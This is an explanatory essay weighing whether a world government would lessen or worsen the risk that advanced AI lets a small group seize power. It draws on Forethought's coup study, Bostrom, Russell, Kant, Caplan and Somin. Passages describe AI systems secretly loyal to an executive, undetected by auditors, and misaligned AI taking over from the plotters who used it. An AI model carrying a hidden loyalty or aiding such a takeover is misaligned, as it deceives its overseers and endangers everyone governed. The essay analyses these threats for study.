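# Would a world government reduce or increase the risk that AI lets a small group seize power?

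## What world government and AI-enabled seizure of power mean

A world government is a single political authority over the whole Earth that can enforce its decisions against any state. None has ever existed, although emperors, popes and philosophers have wanted one since ancient times, often to end war. Some researchers fear that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could let a handful of people, perhaps one person, take over a country without the soldiers, officials and workers that rulers have always depended on. If that country also led the world in AI, they might go on to dominate everyone else. A world government might be able to stop them, which gives the old proposal a new purpose.

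A world government might also be what a small group seizes. To stop a would-be tyrant in any country, it would need enough force to overrule any country, and a small group in control of that force would face no equal. In *What is a Singleton?*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2005) writes that one advantage of a single top-level authority is that it could keep a state, an elite or an individual from using a technological lead to harm or dispossess the rest of humanity. One disadvantage, he writes, is that if such an authority goes bad, a whole civilisation goes bad with it. To provide that advantage, the authority would have to exist before anyone gained such a lead, because otherwise the group with the lead may become the authority itself.

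### World government and its near relations

Proposals for a world government have varied considerably in form. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *World Government* (2006) begins its selective history with Dante, who argued for a universal monarch in the early fourteenth century, reasoning that two equal rulers in dispute need a third party with jurisdiction over both. In 1713, the Abbé de Saint-Pierre proposed a permanent congress of European princes, whose members would jointly take up arms against any prince who defied its rulings. In 1795, Kant distinguished an international state, which would have power over its members, from a federation of peoples, which would have no such power and would exist to keep each member free. He thought only the federation was attainable in his time.

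Kant's distinction survives today as the one between a world government and a treaty body, an international organisation with defined powers and no armed force of its own. The United Nations is the largest treaty body. A United Nations visitors' booklet states that the organisation is not a world government, has no army and imposes no taxes. Under the United Nations Charter, members pay the UN's expenses in shares that the General Assembly sets, and the Security Council obtains troops through agreements that the member states must each ratify.

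The Council does have the legal power to give orders, which all 193 UN members have agreed to carry out. But any decision beyond procedure needs nine of its fifteen votes, and any of the five permanent members (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) can block it. The Charter also bars the UN from intervening in essentially domestic matters, except when the Council takes enforcement action over a threat to peace. A coup inside one country may look domestic. The Council could declare it a threat to peace, but hardly if it took place in a permanent member. The Charter requires parties to a dispute to abstain from votes on peaceful settlement, but not from votes on enforcement. So a permanent member that became a rogue state, one that develops or uses dangerous AI in defiance of rules the others accept, could veto action against itself. CFR Education, the teaching arm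 of an American foreign-policy think tank, concludes that major powers can bypass or ignore the Council.

States can also form a regional bloc, a smaller group that pools enough military, economic and AI capacity to resist outside domination without claiming to govern anyone else.

A de facto world government is an actor that no other can resist, whatever its legal status. It could be a state, an alliance or conceivably a company, and it could arise without a treaty. *AGI and World Government*, a working note from the research organisation Forethought, raises the possibility that the first project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI, meaning AI able to do essentially all the economically useful tasks that people can do) would grow into a de facto world government.

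Bostrom's term "singleton" is broader still. It means a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. The agency must be able to prevent any threat, internal or external, to its own existence and supremacy, and must have effective control over the major features of its domain, including taxation and the allocation of territory. A democratic world republic could qualify, as could a world dictatorship or a friendly superintelligence (an AI far more capable than the best humans in nearly every field). Bostrom also counts a world without an ordinary government in which everyone has come to share the same basic values. But a world government that could defeat any state would not be a singleton if its own guards could seize its headquarters, because a singleton must also be able to prevent internal threats.

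### Why rulers have needed other people

*AI-Enabled Coups* (Forethought, 2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, starts from the fact that even dictators need other people to carry out their orders. Soldiers have to march, clerks have to process the arrests, and workers have to keep the power stations running. The paper observes that this dependence spreads some power through society, because troops can refuse an unlawful order and workers can strike. Military coups are rarely even attempted in mature democracies, which the paper attributes to soldiers who stay loyal to democratic institutions and expect other soldiers to do the same. Because of that expectation, a plotter has to convince each unit that the rest of the army will go along.

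Other kinds of large undertakings have also needed willing people. *Extreme power concentration*, a study by the careers-advice non-profit 80,000 Hours, reports that the Manhattan Project had 130,000 workers at its peak and that Amazon has 1.5 million today. Whoever runs such an enterprise must persuade its workers that the work is good, or at least tolerable.

A seizure of power happens when a small group takes control of a state or larger body outside its legal limits, whether by force or by gradually removing checks. It becomes an AI-enabled coup when AI systems do work that would otherwise need many human supporters. Davidson and his co-authors have in mind AI that surpasses the best human experts at weapons development, strategic planning, persuasion and cyber offence, together with robots that can replace soldiers and manual labourers. They estimate that if such AI needed no more computation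 than a human brain, a company could afford to run millions or billions of copies day and night by 2030. A plotter with that workforce would need to persuade very few people. The machines would not have to replace a whole army, since past coups have succeeded with a few battalions when the plotters could keep other forces from intervening. Afterwards the new ruler could use AI and robots to replace workers who might strike and, in time, the allies who helped.

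AI could also concentrate power more slowly, by changing where governments get their money. 80,000 Hours points out that governments have a selfish reason to look after their citizens, because healthy and contented people produce more, pay more tax and rebel less. That reason would weaken if AI companies came to supply most of a state's revenue, even in a country that still held elections.

All of this presumes AI far beyond what existed when "AI-Enabled Coups" was published in April 2025, as the paper acknowledges, and it also presumes cheap, capable robots. The paper cites a rough estimate by the writer Benjamin Todd that a humanoid robot costs about $18 an hour to operate and could cost less than $1 once production grows, but it adds that building robots able to match people at every task still requires significant technical progress. Market forces might also keep power spread out. 80,000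 Hours mentions that laggards could catch up with the leading developer, or that competition could make strong AI widely available.

### Open loyalty, hidden loyalty and exclusive access

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar identify three risk factors for an AI-enabled seizure of power. AI systems might openly obey one office-holder above all else, they might secretly serve someone, or a few people might keep the strongest systems to themselves.

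Open loyalty would arise if an army or ministry adopted AI that put a president's or general's commands above the law. Forethought does not expect this by default, since government and military systems would attract heavy scrutiny. But a head of state is often the formal commander of the armed forces, and so has a respectable argument for demanding obedience. Even well-meaning people would find it hard to write the AI's instructions. In one of the study's scenarios, a military under pressure from a rival power trains its robots to follow both the law and the head of state, without settling which prevails when they conflict. Someone would have to decide beforehand what a weapon should do in a constitutional crisis, when authorities disagree about what is legal, and many people would be reluctant to leave that judgement to the weapon.

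A system with a hidden loyalty appears to serve the institution that uses it while advancing someone else's interests, much as a spy does. The study considers executives of leading AI companies the most likely beneficiaries, because they control where the systems are built. If AI takes over the work of building AI, a hidden loyalty in one generation could pass to the next, and from there into governments and armed forces that had no part in creating it. It is uncertain how likely inspectors are to catch it. The study judged in 2025 that giving a prominent system a hidden loyalty without anyone noticing would be very difficult, and it accepts that detection will improve along with concealment. The risk it identifies is mainly that an auditor whose own AI is much weaker than the company's may be unable to detect the loyalty.

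Exclusive access is dangerous even if no army or ministry has handed its work to AI. If everyone had equally strong AI, different groups could keep one another in check. Forethought expects access to narrow, both among organisations and inside them. Fewer organisations may be able to build the strongest systems as the price of compute (the specialised chips and data centres that train and run AI) rises, or as governments merge projects for security. AI that improves AI could also set off an intelligence explosion, a burst of very rapid progress that could put one developer far ahead of the rest. Inside the remaining organisations, researchers now use the best systems because their work requires it. Once AI does the research, they will no longer have that reason for access, but a chief executive or head of state can still demand it. Anyone who has the model weights (the numbers that make up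 a trained AI system) and enough compute can run that system, so very few people may hold the permissions that matter most.

The risk factors also reinforce one another. An executive whose AI workforce obeys only him has no human colleagues who might object to a hidden loyalty. A president who alone has superhuman political advice could more easily get obedient machines into the army. According to the paper, having several AI companies with similar capabilities would reduce the danger but not remove it.

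### Seizure by people and takeover by AI

In every case so far, people give the orders. An AI takeover is different because misaligned AI systems, meaning those with goals that nobody meant to give them, take power for themselves. 80,000 Hours notes that some of the dynamics that could let misaligned systems seize power could also let the humans who control AI do so.

Alignment is the effort to make AI pursue the goals its makers intend. AI could enable a coup whether or not this effort succeeds. An aligned system can faithfully pursue the goals of one person. Forethought also describes plotters who do not notice that their AI is misaligned, stage a successful coup with its help, and later lose power to it.

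Reducing one danger can make the other worse. Merging all AI development into a single project might calm a race between developers, fund more safety work and better protect model weights from theft. Forethought argues that it would also make a coup more likely, because the government and the army would then depend on one supplier whose work no outsider was competent to check. People disagree about global authorities largely because they differ on which of the two dangers they fear more.

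### One state, the whole world, and a world body

A small group can take over a state, a state can come to dominate the world, and a small group can take over a world body. These are separate events with different causes, and a measure that prevents one may have no effect on another or may make it more likely.

A group that seizes one state leaves other governments in place. 80,000 Hours observes that no single institution today, not even the most powerful government, makes all the important decisions, so a group that seized one might still be far from deciding everyone's future. World domination also does not require a coup. An elected government with a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to dominate the world, could impose its will on foreigners who never had a vote. The essay *how to make the future better* treats keeping democracies from turning autocratic as a separate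 task from keeping autocracies from becoming hegemonic once AGI exists.

An invented case shows how seizing one state can lead to dominating the world. The republic of Verrin is two years ahead of every other country in AI, and its army has replaced most of its infantry with machines programmed to obey the president over the courts. The president loses an election and refuses to leave. The supreme court orders him out and the generals side with the court, but they no longer command anyone who could remove him. So far he controls only Verrin, and its neighbours still have their own parliaments and armies. He then turns the country's AI to military research. Within a year Verrin can disable any rival's forces with few losses of its own, and he offers the other governments terms under which they close their large data centres and admit his inspectors but remain nominally independent. One after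 another they accept, which makes Verrin a de facto world government under one man. If Verrin's lead had been two months, rivals might have matched the new weapons before he could use them, and his rule might not have spread beyond Verrin.

Forethought takes the same path seriously for real countries. It says that a successful coup in the country leading in AI, which it took to be the United States in 2025 and possibly China later, could give the coup's leaders effective control over the rest of the world. It adds that these rulers might stay in power indefinitely by having AI preserve their goals. This would be lock-in, meaning a state of affairs that becomes extremely hard to reverse.

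Capture means that a small group gains control of an institution whose founders meant it to answer to many. How much power the group gains depends on what the institution controls. A clique that captured the United Nations Secretariat today would acquire offices, a staff and some influence, but no army and no power to tax. Nobody in Verrin's story captured a world body, but a world authority with its own forces, or with control over the world's compute, could have made the seizure of power harder or easier. It might have forbidden the obedient army or removed the president after the election. But if the president had headed the authority itself when he refused to leave, he would not have needed a two-year lead over other states, because they would already have given up the means to resist him.

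## The case that a global authority would prevent seizures of power

An authority able to forbid the Verrin president's obedient army would have had to be stronger than Verrin. The British philosopher Bertrand Russell wanted an authority that strong. In his 1950 essay *The Future of Mankind*, he predicted that one of three things would happen before the end of the twentieth century: human life would end, a catastrophic loss of population would return the survivors to barbarism, or a single government would unite the world and hold all the major weapons of war. Russell was thinking about war between states, and Bostrom, in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), was also thinking mainly about destruction. Neither set out to show that a global authority would prevent coups, so anyone using their arguments for that purpose has to extend them.

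### Russell's single government

Russell took his reasoning from Thomas Hobbes, the seventeenth-century English philosopher who argued that people without a common ruler live in a war of all against all and escape it by submitting to a sovereign. States have no common ruler. In a 1916 article quoted in Anta's *Bertrand Russell*, Russell wrote that states claiming absolute sovereignty settle their external affairs purely by force, as people do in Hobbes's state of nature. Hobbes saw no prospect of a sovereign over states, but Russell thought that every valid argument for national government also applied to international government. He also thought that while states went on fighting each other, "only inefficiency can preserve the human race".

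Russell did not think the idea was utopian. Trainer (2005), in *Solitary, Poor, Nasty, Brutish and Short*, quotes his comparison with medieval Europe, where barons could defy the king from their castles until artillery could knock the castles down. Russell wanted nuclear weapons to give a central government the same power over sovereign states. That government would have to be the only one with nuclear weapons, but it would rarely have to fire them, just as a national government rarely needs cannon against criminals.

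The Spectator (1947) reported a speech in which he dismissed all resolutions outlawing the atomic bomb as futile. He approved of the Lilienthal report, an American plan for international control of atomic energy, and thought its inspections might stop countries from making bombs in peacetime. But he said that only a world government with a monopoly of the major weapons could stop them in wartime. A country losing a war has every reason to expel the inspectors and restart its factories, and an agreement would leave it able to do so.

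Russell had been making this case for more than thirty years when he lectured in Australia on the obstacles to world government (Russell, 1950). In 1959 he described a world federation whose constitution would grant it only the powers needed to prevent war, and would forbid it to interfere with any member's religion, economic structure or political system.

His prediction failed, since humanity had neither destroyed itself with nuclear weapons nor formed a world government, as UnHerd (2021) pointed out. That counts against the claim that only a world government could have prevented catastrophe, but less so if the world was lucky. Bostrom cites one estimate, based on near misses, that the superpowers had a less than even chance of avoiding nuclear war. He also cites two scholars of international security, Kenneth Waltz and John Mueller, who thought the danger was always very low.

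### Bostrom's vulnerable world

Bostrom extends the worry about nuclear weapons to inventions in general. He compares inventing to drawing balls from an urn, where nobody can put a ball back. Most so far have been white (beneficial) and some grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it.

To illustrate a black ball, he imagines that a nuclear bomb needed only glass, metal and a battery. Humanity was lucky that a real one takes several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which makes it hard to build. In his scenario, a government could try to ban nuclear physics, but someone would leak the secret and foreign scientists would discover it themselves. Eventually extortionists, nihilists and people who just wanted to see what would happen would start destroying cities.

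Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that, if technology keeps advancing, the devastation of civilisation will at some point become extremely likely unless the world leaves the "semi-anarchic default condition". By devastation he means something at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world economic output lasting over a decade. He regards the hypothesis as an open question, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

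The semi-anarchic default condition has three parts. The first is a limited capacity for preventive policing. States cannot watch people closely enough to make it virtually impossible for a small group to do something that more than 99 per cent of the population strongly opposes. The second is a limited capacity for global governance. There is no reliable way to make states cooperate when their vital security interests are at stake. The third is diverse motives. Many people and states want money, power or status, and a few, whom Bostrom calls the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves.

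Which part matters most depends on the technology. If anyone could build a city-destroying bomb, the remedy would have to be policing. Persuasion would achieve little, because a handful of people willing to use such bombs might be enough to cause catastrophe; Bostrom thinks halving their number might cut this kind of risk by only 5 or 10 per cent. If only states could build the weapon, but the first to strike would win safely, better domestic policing would not help, because the state itself would be the attacker. Only a body that could order every state to disarm, and check that it had, would remove the temptation to strike first.

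Some technologies would call for both close monitoring within states and global governance. Suppose one malicious person could release a disease that killed billions. Every state would have to monitor its citizens closely, and any state that refused, perhaps because its constitution guarantees privacy, would endanger everyone else. Global governance would be needed to make that state comply. Bostrom finds other remedies only partial. He thinks halting all invention would itself be a catastrophe. He considers it worth trying to slow dangerous technologies and speed up protective ones, but this would fail if the protective ones turned out to be much harder to invent.

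He illustrates extreme policing with a "High-tech Panopticon", in which everyone wears a necklace of cameras and microphones with the deliberately Orwellian name "freedom tag". Software interprets the recordings as they arrive and passes anything suspicious to an officer, who can question the wearer or send the police. The system would cost about $140 per person per year, less than 1 per cent of world output.

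Bostrom says that a general defence against weapons anyone could make would require constant worldwide surveillance. But he also writes that surveillance could protect despots from rebellion and let an intolerant majority impose itself on all aspects of life. He returns to his earlier warning about a world authority that goes bad, and adds that one captured by a pernicious ideology or special interest might never allow the political experiments that could show people a better way. His argument gives a pro tanto reason for stronger policing and global governance, meaning one that other reasons may outweigh. He does not say whether they do, although readers sometimes take the Panopticon as his recommendation.

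### From devastation to seizure of power

If a bloodless coup killed few people and left the economy intact, it would not meet Bostrom's main definition of devastation. He also defines a stricter version of the hypothesis, about human extinction or the permanent blighting of humanity's future. A tyranny that nobody could ever remove would presumably meet that definition.

Bostrom comes closest to describing an AI-enabled coup in a footnote, where he imagines rulers who would kill a large part of their own population to stay in power. Today revolts and economic collapse would usually defeat them, but a centralised AI police force and robot workers could remove both obstacles. He adds that such rulers would have less reason to kill, since they would be secure and could cheaply give everyone a high standard of living. In this case the police who should stop the small group work for it. Giving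 the state better surveillance would only help the plotters, so any protection has to come from outside the state, which is the strongest reason for wanting a global authority.

A global authority could protect people from seizures of power in four ways. It could detect a state's secret AI project, stop the project before it gains a decisive lead, act on behalf of citizens after a small group has seized their government, and end the race that pushes states to automate their armies and centralise AI.

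To detect a secret project, a global authority would need inspectors with the right to enter data centres and see who owns large numbers of advanced chips. It would not need to make everyone wear freedom tags, because a project capable of outpacing the rest of the world would probably need enormous amounts of compute, which only a few states and companies could assemble. If a small group could eventually do the same work with ordinary equipment, the authority would have to watch far more people.

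An agreement between states is enough for inspection as long as governments let the inspectors in, and most current proposals for inspecting AI rely on one. A world government would have the advantage when a state refused. Under either arrangement, inspectors would find it harder to detect secretly loyal AI than to find data centres. A president could train a system to be secretly loyal to him at a site that inspectors had approved, and counting the chips there would not show whom it obeyed. Inspectors would also need access to the model weights and training records, and that access would give spies a reason to recruit them.

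Control over the supply of chips is the mildest power that might stop a seizure in time. A world government could license every sale, and the few countries that make advanced chips could do much the same by agreement. But chips that a state already has would keep working, and a state with its own factories could make more. Somebody would then have to use force, either through sabotage or by attacking the data centres. For nuclear weapons, Bostrom suggests that a global institution could keep some of its own as a buffer against any state that tried to break out.

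Russell considered a question similar to whether an alliance could supply the force instead. According to Trainer, he argued at the start of the First World War that an international council should rely on moral force alone. He assumed the council would have to borrow its members' armies, and he feared that hostile states would combine to defy it, neutral ones would refuse to help, and a world war would result. By the following year he had decided that the council needed a force under its direct control.

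Speed makes Russell's later view more persuasive for AI. If an intelligence explosion could produce a decisive lead in months, the lead might become impossible to overcome before allies agreed on whose troops to send. Bostrom similarly points out that international negotiations can take decades, while the time between a clear warning of a danger and the last chance to act could be very short. States could save some of that time by agreeing beforehand on automatic penalties, such as an immediate end to chip sales, or by planning a joint attack. But each state could still back out when it was time to act, especially if the target had nuclear weapons. A world government with its own force would not need their agreement, although it too could be slow if its constitution required long deliberation.

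To act for citizens after a seizure of power, a global authority would need force and the right to decide who lawfully governs a country. Russell's federation would not have had that right. A president who ignored an election but threatened no other state would have broken none of the federation's rules, and its ban on interfering with a member's political system would have protected him. Bostrom's argument also supports only the capacity to resolve disputes that could devastate civilisation. An authority that protected citizens from their own rulers would need a much wider mandate than either argument justifies. It would have to judge disputed elections and emergency decrees, and a ruler who gradually removed checks on his power might never do anything that clearly called for intervention.

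States could do part of this by agreement, for example by consenting in advance to outside help if someone overthrew their elected government, and regional organisations have sometimes intervened after coups. But rescue can be dangerous. Bostrom mentions that at one point during the coup against Mikhail Gorbachev in August 1991, the plotters held all three of the Soviet Union's nuclear briefcases. Any foreign army that came to help Gorbachev would have risked nuclear war with people whose intentions it could only guess. A usurper's automated army would pose the same kind of danger to rescuers. Under a world government of Russell's type, no member would own such weapons, so disarmament would protect citizens more than rescue would.

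Fear of foreign rivals gives a leader one of the best arguments for automating an army quickly and merging AI companies into one project. Both steps remove people who might refuse an unlawful order. Einstein (1950) wrote in *Arms Can Bring No Security* that every step in the nuclear arms race seemed to follow unavoidably from the one before. Bostrom describes a similar problem in AI, where a leading developer may have to choose between launching a system before it is safe and losing the lead to someone more reckless. If states trusted a global authority to prevent attacks, they could take more time to decide whom their machines should obey.

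States would trust a world government only if its inspectors could find violations and its forces could stop them. The historical evidence is mixed on whether an agreement could offer the same reassurance. Bostrom partly credits treaties and other efforts against proliferation for keeping the number of nuclear-armed states to nine, and he counts the Montreal Protocol, which phased out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, as a success. Yet the superpowers spent decades in fear of annihilation and achieved only limited disarmament. An agreement on AI would be most fragile if the first state to break it gained a permanent advantage. A world government would not remove every motive for automating armies, either. Robot soldiers might be cheaper than human ones, and a president who distrusted his own generals would want them even if no foreign country threatened him.

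### Whether anyone could create it peacefully

A state that expected others to disarm it by force might fight while it still could. Bertrand Russell knew this, and for a time he accepted the risk. Writing about the atomic bomb, he hoped the next world war would leave one power strong enough to impose peace on everyone else. In a 1945 article he said he would rather see the United States conquer the world than see several independent great powers continue.

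Perkins (1994) distinguishes two versions of the claim that Russell advocated preventive war. He may have wanted the West simply to attack the Soviet Union, or to threaten an attack unless the Soviets accepted world government or international control of atomic energy. Perkins thinks Russell held the second view in the early years after the Second World War, when only the United States had the bomb, and the threat depended on that monopoly. Once the Soviets had their own bomb, Trainer writes, Russell retreated from the idea of creating a world government by force and looked increasingly to the United Nations.

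A country with a large but temporary lead in AI could make the same kind of threat. If the threat worked, the country would become a de facto world government, as Verrin did. Bostrom accepts that one dominant superpower could, in theory, protect civilisation from devastation. But it would not protect people from a seizure of power, because domination by one state is part of what they fear. Countries that expected such a threat would also have a reason to hide their AI projects, or to attack before the leading country was ready.

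Supporters of a world government can reply that it should come by consent. Russell preferred this route, and eventually proposed gradually enlarging the powers of the United Nations until only its forces could act beyond national borders. Bostrom likewise recommends using times of relative peace to build stronger ways of settling disputes. Consent would avoid the quicker route, which looks a lot like conquest, but it may be too slow. A gradual transfer of power might take generations, and AI could give one state a decisive lead much sooner.

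### Whether anyone could trust it

In 1938 Russell warned that even in democracies, police forces tend to acquire an undesirable independent power if nobody checks them. Trainer asks why an international police force would be any different. Russell's answer was that people raise objections to an international army that apply equally to national ones. A national army could in theory overthrow its government too, he argued, but civil authorities had found reliable ways to prevent that in the United States, in Russia and even in Nazi Germany.

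The German example undermines the reassurance, because Hitler's control over his army did not protect the people he used it against. Also, the methods Russell had in mind worked on human soldiers, and they might fail if the world government's forces were largely automated.

Russell conceded that an international government might be oppressive at first. He wrote that national governments had also been oppressive when they were new, and that people had made them freer over thousands of years. He also observed that the worst tyrannies had been brief, and that only a generation separated Genghis Khan from Kublai Khan. This reassurance assumes that tyrannies will continue to end, but AI might make it possible for one to last forever.

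Bostrom puts more weight on design. He suggests a surveillance system that would operate only if several independent parties gave permission, and that would show each official only the information that official needed. He leaves open how likely anyone is to achieve this. He concedes that a surveillance system left on standby would create a risk of what he calls "turnkey totalitarianism", since a later government could switch it on. But he argues that a careful system, started in calm times, might keep frightened governments from building a worse one in a crisis.

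### Whether surveillance would lower the total risk

Hanson (2018), in *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, doubts that technology is making the world steadily more vulnerable in the way Bostrom fears, and warns against relying too heavily on governance. Other critics deny that mass surveillance would make people safer, even if Bostrom is right about black balls. They argue that a state with total surveillance may still fail to act on what it learns, may use the system to protect itself, and might even create new dangers to stay in power. They would rather spread protective technology, such as vaccines and good masks, which could reduce the harm from an engineered disease without surveillance.

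Bostrom's defenders reply that a technology is a black ball only if such protections fail, so the critics are disputing whether black balls exist. They add that inventing a protection is much quicker than getting it to everyone, while an attacker may need to succeed only once. Both points are fair, but neither addresses the worry about what the state would do with the system. Bostrom notes that strong governments have fought the bloodiest wars, because they could tax, conscript and persuade their people effectively. He also says that without a reliable way to settle international disputes, better domestic surveillance might make such wars more likely.

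The critics' worry is more serious for seizures of power than for disease. A system that records everyone and can send police anywhere does not help anyone make a virus, but it would be extremely useful to a tyrant. Suppose, with invented numbers, that without a global authority there is a 10 per cent chance this century that a small group seizes a leading state and then dominates the world, and that an authority would cut this to 2 per cent. The authority would lower the total risk only if the chance of a small group capturing it and using it to rule the world was less than about 8 per cent. An authority limited to inspecting data centres would give a group that captured it much less power to rule than one that ran the Panopticon, but it would also be less able to stop a state that refused to let inspectors in.

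## The case that a world government would be the most dangerous concentration of power

In the *First Supplement* to *Perpetual Peace* (1795), Kant argued that independent states with no federation between them are already in a condition of war. He still preferred this to a universal monarchy, which would arise when one power outgrew its neighbours and absorbed them. He thought laws lose force as the territory they cover expands, so the monarchy would turn into a "soulless despotism" and finally collapse into anarchy.

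Kant accepted that every ruler would like to secure lasting peace by ruling everyone, but he thought differences of language and religion stood in the way. These differences bred hatred and supplied pretexts for war, but he expected that as peoples became more cultured, they would agree on a peace that rested on a balance between vigorous competitors rather than on everyone's weakness, as it would under a despot.

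The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this objection to world government the tyranny argument, and describes a version in which the government becomes an inescapable tyranny that can make humanity serve its interests. The despotism Kant predicted would eventually have collapsed, so anyone who thinks a world government would be the most dangerous concentration of power has to explain why it would last.

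### How totalitarian regimes have ended

The economist Bryan Caplan offered an explanation in *The totalitarian threat*, a chapter in Bostrom and Cirkovic's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008). He wrote on the economics blog Econlib (2005) that most of the other contributors were natural scientists who studied dangers such as asteroids and nuclear war.

A totalitarian government, as Caplan uses the term, tries to turn ordinary, self-interested people into willing servants of their rulers. An authoritarian government can be brutal too, but it makes less effort to remake its subjects. Caplan borrows a list of totalitarianism's usual features from the historian Richard Pipes: an official ideology that covers everything, a single party under a leader, police terror, party control of the armed forces and the media, and central command of the economy. Modern estimates are that the Soviet Union killed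 about 20 million civilians, Nazi Germany 25 million and Maoist China 65 million.

The main totalitarian regimes did not last long, and Caplan asks whether that was inherent or accidental. Military defeat ended Nazi Germany after less than thirteen years. As dictator, Hitler faced no serious opposition at home, and his generals wanted a less aggressive foreign policy, so Caplan thinks he could have ruled for life if he had been more cautious abroad. Stalin and Mao did rule for life, and their regimes softened only under their successors. Khrushchev killed far fewer people than Stalin and released most of the slave labourers. The colleagues who later removed him stopped public discussion of the party's past "mistakes", but they did not bring back mass murder. By 1985 the leadership was running out of reliable veterans of the Stalin years and appointed Mikhail Gorbachev, who was 54. His reforms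 began moderately but escalated, and the Soviet Union disintegrated in 1991. In China, Deng Xiaoping won power after Mao's death in 1976. He effectively returned farming to private hands and made ideology matter much less in daily life, so China remained a dictatorship but became authoritarian rather than totalitarian.

Caplan argues that communism changed because its new leaders were unwilling to keep sacrificing lives and wealth to the old policies, not because it did not work. He points out that communist rule was very secure while Stalin and Mao were starving millions of people, and that the reforms came when conditions were comparatively good. More ruthless colleagues could have kept such leaders out of power. The Politburo could have considered only hard-liners in 1985, and Mao could have had Deng killed.

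Caplan thinks successors lost faith largely because freer countries existed. People there were obviously richer and happier, and senior officials were especially likely to see this. A totalitarian regime could protect its future leaders from such comparisons by cutting off contact with foreigners, as North Korea and communist Albania did. But a country that cannot borrow ideas falls behind, and its neighbours may eventually become strong enough to remove its rulers at little risk to themselves.

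A totalitarian world government would not face this choice. Its officials would have no direct evidence that a better way of life was possible, and it could stagnate without any rival overtaking it. Stagnation might even help the regime last, since a ban on all change is easier to follow than a ban on only the changes that threaten it. Caplan thinks a world divided among a few totalitarian states, as in George Orwell's *1984*, would be nearly as stable, because none of them would make the others look bad. He therefore sees free countries as the safeguard, and at least one country is more likely to be free if there are many.

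A government of this kind might also be bad at the job that supporters of a global authority want it to do. Stalin ignored overwhelming evidence that Hitler was about to invade, and Caplan attributes such failures partly to officials' fear of reporting bad news. Caplan grants that totalitarian states can do very well at a task once they take it seriously, as Stalin did with the atomic bomb. But a world government created to watch for catastrophe would lose much of its value if its inspectors were afraid to speak.

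Caplan acknowledges that there are few historical cases, since the collapses across the Soviet bloc were so closely connected that they count as essentially one observation. Germany and China bring the total to about three, and only two of those involve disillusioned successors. North Korea has since added some evidence, having passed power from father to son twice with a much richer South Korea next door. This supports Caplan's view that isolation can preserve a tyranny for a few generations. It also suggests that free neighbours may take a very long time to end one, particularly if it has nuclear weapons.

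### What Caplan's probabilities mean

Caplan estimates a 5 per cent chance that a totalitarian world government will emerge in the next thousand years and last for at least a thousand. He lowers the figure to 0.1 per cent if the number of independent countries does not fall during that time, and raises it to 25 per cent if that number falls to one. He also considers cheap and accurate genetic tests for personality, which a regime could use to keep independent thinkers out of the party. With such tests, he puts the chance at 3 per cent if parents alone decided how to use them, and 10 per cent if governments regulated them extensively.

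Caplan, an economist, calls these numbers guesswork. He offers them because giving a number shows how worried someone is and forces them to adjust it when new evidence arrives. In a 2008 Econlib blog post, he repeated the 5 per cent and said that such a government was probably more likely than most people think.

Caplan's figures do not quite fit his statement elsewhere in the chapter that world government seems likely to emerge gradually over a few centuries. If "likely" means more than half, and a single world state has a 25 per cent chance of becoming a lasting tyranny, then the overall chance of a lasting tyranny must be more than 12.5 per cent. His overall figure of 5 per cent allows at most a one in five chance of a single world state. Caplan must therefore think either that a world state is less likely than his statement suggests, or that a lasting tyranny is more likely than 5 per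 cent.

The gap between 0.1 and 25 per cent is weaker evidence against unification than it looks, because much of it follows from the definition. A totalitarian world government can hardly exist while the world still has as many independent countries as it does today. All of those countries could be dictatorships and the estimate would still be 0.1 per cent. The 25 per cent is more informative, because it is a guess about how often a single world state would become totalitarian and stay that way.

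Caplan's 25 per cent estimate does not measure the chance that a small group would seize a world government. A clique that ruled the planet without caring what its subjects believed would not be totalitarian in his sense, and its regime might be easier to maintain than the one he describes. He notes in passing that authoritarian governments have been quite durable even with freer countries around them, since many provide enough prosperity that their people can look abroad without becoming very disillusioned. If a small group wanted only power, the risk might be higher than 25 per cent, although the result would probably be less terrible.

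Caplan expected a world government to arrive by small steps. The European Union might inspire similar unions elsewhere, which could eventually merge. Or states might set up a global environmental agency, give it the power over their economies that it needed, and find that it had taken over much of their domestic policy. He worried most that exaggerated fears of some other catastrophe would persuade people to unite the world, and that the union would then become totalitarian. If humanity were doomed without drastic action, he accepted that a small chance of tyranny would be the lesser evil. But he thought history showed that people tend to overrate the need for drastic action.

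### Nowhere to go and nothing to compare

The legal scholar Ilya Somin also opposes world government, but he cares most about the individual's freedom to leave. He favours free trade and a strong presumption of open borders, and calls nationalism one of the greatest evils of the modern world. He set out his view in *A Cosmopolitan Case Against World Government* (Somin, 2017) and later revised it for the Cato Institute, an American libertarian think tank.

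People under an oppressive world government would have no other country to move to. Somin calls moving to a better-governed place "foot voting". People choosing where to live have good reason to compare their options, because they will get the result of their choice. Most voters have little reason to learn about politics, because a single ballot almost never changes an election. Voting might still remove bad leaders, but Somin expects voters to understand a world government even less well than they understand their own governments.

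Other societies also serve as examples. According to Somin, the West's example helped bring down communism in Eastern Europe, and the new democracies in Spain and Portugal probably encouraged others in Latin America. Caplan focused on officials who lose faith when they see how foreigners live, and Somin adds that ordinary citizens also see this and demand the same for themselves.

He concedes that a world government might make migration easier by abolishing barriers between countries. People could then choose among regions with different local policies. This would help someone fleeing a corrupt province, but not someone fleeing the central government.

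Somin shows how a small risk can grow by imagining a democratic world government with a 1 per cent chance of becoming a dictatorship in any year. He writes that this adds up to 37 per cent over a century, but that is actually the chance that democracy survives, since 0.99 multiplied by itself a hundred times is about 0.37. The chance of dictatorship is about 63 per cent, so he understates his own case.

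The result depends heavily on the annual figure, which Somin chose as an illustration. At 0.1 per cent a year, the risk over a century is only about 10 per cent. He suspects the true figure could be higher than 1 per cent, because most people have never lived in a liberal democracy or have done so only briefly. The same arithmetic applies to every national democracy, and several have failed and later recovered. The risk is alarming for a world government only if a global dictatorship would be permanent. Somin guesses that, even with a world government, the chance of global totalitarianism within a century or two is "far less than 50 percent".

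AI might weaken the protection that other countries provide. Caplan mentions that governments treat people better when they compete for residents and capital. But a ruler whose income comes from automated factories would lose little if his subjects left, and might be glad to see them go. Emigration would still protect the people who leave, but it would put less pressure on the ruler to treat everyone else well.

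### What AI would add

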